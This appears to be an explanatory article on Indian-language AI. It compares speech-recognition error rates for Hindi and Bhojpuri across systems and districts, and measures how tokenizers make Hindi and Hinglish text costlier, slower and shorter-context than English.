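AI4Bharat and Josh Talks published the speech test in April 2026. In August they launched a wider platform under the same name, which also covers Indian legal reasoning and documents in Indian scripts, according to Rediff.

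The speech test uses unscripted phone conversations between paid contributors. Its Hindi part has 46.9 hours of speech from 4,270 people in 306 districts. Bhogale and colleagues matched the amount of speech from each region to that region's population. They favoured recordings with rare words, which makes the test harder than ordinary conversation. They also removed the recordings with the poorest sound, which makes it easier.

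The word error rates below come from Josh Talks' draft report *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?*, published in August 2026. They allow for different spellings.

| System | Hindi (%) | Bhojpuri (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Saaras v3, from Sarvam | 3.8 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7 | 15.3 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| IndicConformer, from AI4Bharat | 6.5 | 30.3 |
| OpenAI Realtime Whisper | 10.4 | 31.2 |
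| GPT-4o Mini Transcribe | 17.7 | 45.2 |

Saaras v3 gets about one word in 26 wrong in Hindi and more than one in six in Bhojpuri. India's census counts Bhojpuri speakers as Hindi speakers, so a company that quotes its Hindi error rate for all of them would mislead many of them. Part of the gap may come from missing language settings. When a system had no Bhojpuri option, Bhogale and colleagues named the language in a prompt where they could and otherwise used the Hindi setting.

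Hindi error rates fell between April and August, but this doesn't show that the systems improved. The error rate for IndicConformer, an open model from 2024, fell from 8.2% to 6.5%, which suggests that the scoring changed. Comparing OpenAI's two systems within the August results is safer. Realtime Whisper, which wasn't in the April test, makes about 40% fewer errors in Hindi than GPT-4o Mini Transcribe.

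Josh Talks also divided Scribe v2's Hindi results by the speaker's home district. Error rates ranged from 2.4% to 12.1% across 238 districts. The report identifies the Haryanvi-speaking area near Delhi as a weak spot. In Sonipat, for instance, Scribe v2 got 9.45% of words wrong.

That conclusion needs some care, because Scribe v2's error rate for the whole state of Haryana was 6.06%, barely above its Hindi average of 5.90%, and it did worse in Aligarh, in Uttar Pradesh, than in most Haryana districts. Some districts had only about 20 short recordings, so chance probably explains part of the range between districts. The strongest system got only 3.59% of words wrong in Haryana, so the local accent can't be an insurmountable problem.

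Scribe v2 also made more mistakes with men's speech than with women's. The median gap was 1.55 percentage points across the districts with enough speakers of both sexes.

Average error rates may understate errors on spoken commands, which are often very short. Across all the languages it supports, Amazon Transcribe had an error rate of 10.45% on recordings longer than five seconds and 18.74% on those under two seconds. A request such as *light band karo* ("turn off the light") gives the software little context, and one wrong word can make the command fail.

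Mixing languages causes some stranger mistakes. In one Hindi sentence, Scribe v2 replaced the English word "hygiene" with the Korean word for "environment". Such substitutions affected only 0.14% of recordings across all languages, but they would confuse users.

Older tests missed many of these problems because they used recordings of people reading aloud. Volunteer recordings can also be unrealistic. *Vividh-ASR*, which grades speech by difficulty, groups the Hindi recordings from the volunteer project Common Voice with studio speech because they sound so much like reading.

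Hindi was also missing from the multilingual part of the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking of speech recognition systems. That part covered five European languages. Bezzam, Banga and colleagues report in *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* that the ranking now has Hindi and Indian English datasets.

A voice assistant can transcribe every word correctly and still misunderstand the speaker. *IndicFDB* (2026) uses 12,350 samples in ten languages, including Hindi, to test how voice assistants handle pauses, turns, interruptions and backchannels, the short responses people make to show that they are listening. If a customer murmurs *haan, haan* ("yes, yes") while an assistant is explaining a loan, the assistant should usually carry on. It would be a mistake to stop talking or to take the murmur as consent to apply.

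### Why Hindi needs more tokens

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a piece of text. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. To build a tokenizer, developers typically start with bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly join the pair that occurs most often in a large collection of writing. Common English words soon become single tokens.

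A tokenizer has more bytes to join in Hindi than in English because computers usually store a Devanagari character as three bytes and an English letter as one. The word *loan* takes four bytes, while लोन, the same word in Devanagari, takes nine. If the text used to build the tokenizer contains little Hindi, its vocabulary may fill up before it has joined many Hindi characters into words. GPT-4's tokenizer averages only about one Devanagari character per token.

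In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, and Ahia and colleagues showed that this made commercial models more expensive for speakers of many languages.

Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, measured how much of the gap remains. For Hindi, they divided the number of tokens in 2,009 sentences by the number in the matching English sentences. For Hinglish, they did the same with 13,732 social media posts and their English translations. The last column compares romanised Hindi with the same text in Devanagari.

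| Tokenizer | Hindi ÷ English | Hinglish ÷ English | Romanised ÷ Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.78 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.81 | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 1.57 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| Sarvam-30B and 105B | 1.31 | 1.20 | 1.23 |

OpenAI cut the extra tokens needed for Hindi from 378% with GPT-4 to 57% with GPT-4o, mainly by using a tokenizer with a much larger vocabulary. DeepSeek had not caught up by November 2026, when it was still selling V4 models that split ordinary text into tokens the same way as DeepSeek-V3. Claude and Gemini are missing from the comparison because their tokenizers aren't public.

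A low ratio can be misleading if a tokenizer is also inefficient in English. Sarvam-1, an older Indian model, has a Hindi ratio of 1.14, but it needs 17% more tokens than GPT-4o for the same English text. When their Hindi token counts are divided by GPT-4o's English count, Sarvam-1 and Sarvam-30B both have a ratio of 1.33.

Changing an existing model's vocabulary can also help. In *Nanda Family*, Singh, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) expanded Llama's vocabulary by 20% with Hindi tokens. This halved the number of tokens needed for Hindi without making English less efficient.

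Hindi typed in Latin letters used to need fewer tokens than Devanagari, but models that handle Devanagari better have removed that advantage. Romanising a Hindi sentence cut its token count by 60% with GPT-4, but raises it by 8% with GPT-4o and by 23% with Sarvam-30B. The sentences were carefully romanised text from Wikipedia, so hurried messages with irregular spelling may give different results. A health service whose users mostly type Hindi in Latin letters should therefore count the tokens in its users' messages before choosing a model.

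### Price, speed and length

To show what the extra tokens cost, Arimbur and colleagues imagined a customer service chatbot handling 100,000 conversations a month. In English, each conversation would use 800 tokens for the customer's side and 400 for the replies. They used the prices of 5 November 2026 and assumed that the ratios above applied to these conversations.

| Model | English (rupees a month) | Hinglish | Hindi |
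|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56,600 | 72,600 | 89,100 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6,800 | 9,100 | 19,100 |
| Sarvam 105B | 3,600 | 4,300 | 4,700 |

The choice of model affects cost more than the language does. Hindi on Sarvam 105B costs less than a tenth as much as English on GPT-4o, although these figures don't account for answer quality. The actual cost difference between languages would be smaller for a chatbot with long English instructions, since the company would pay the same for those whatever language the customer used.

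Extra tokens also make replies slower, because models generally generate one token at a time. At the same number of tokens per second, a reply that took 10 seconds in English would take about 16 seconds in Hindi with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 48 seconds with GPT-4's.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. A window that holds 100 pages of English would hold about 21 pages of Hindi with GPT-4's tokenizer, 64 with GPT-4o's and 76 with Sarvam-30B's. Someone asking a short question about a loan wouldn't notice the difference, but a lawyer with a long case file in Hindi might have to split it up.
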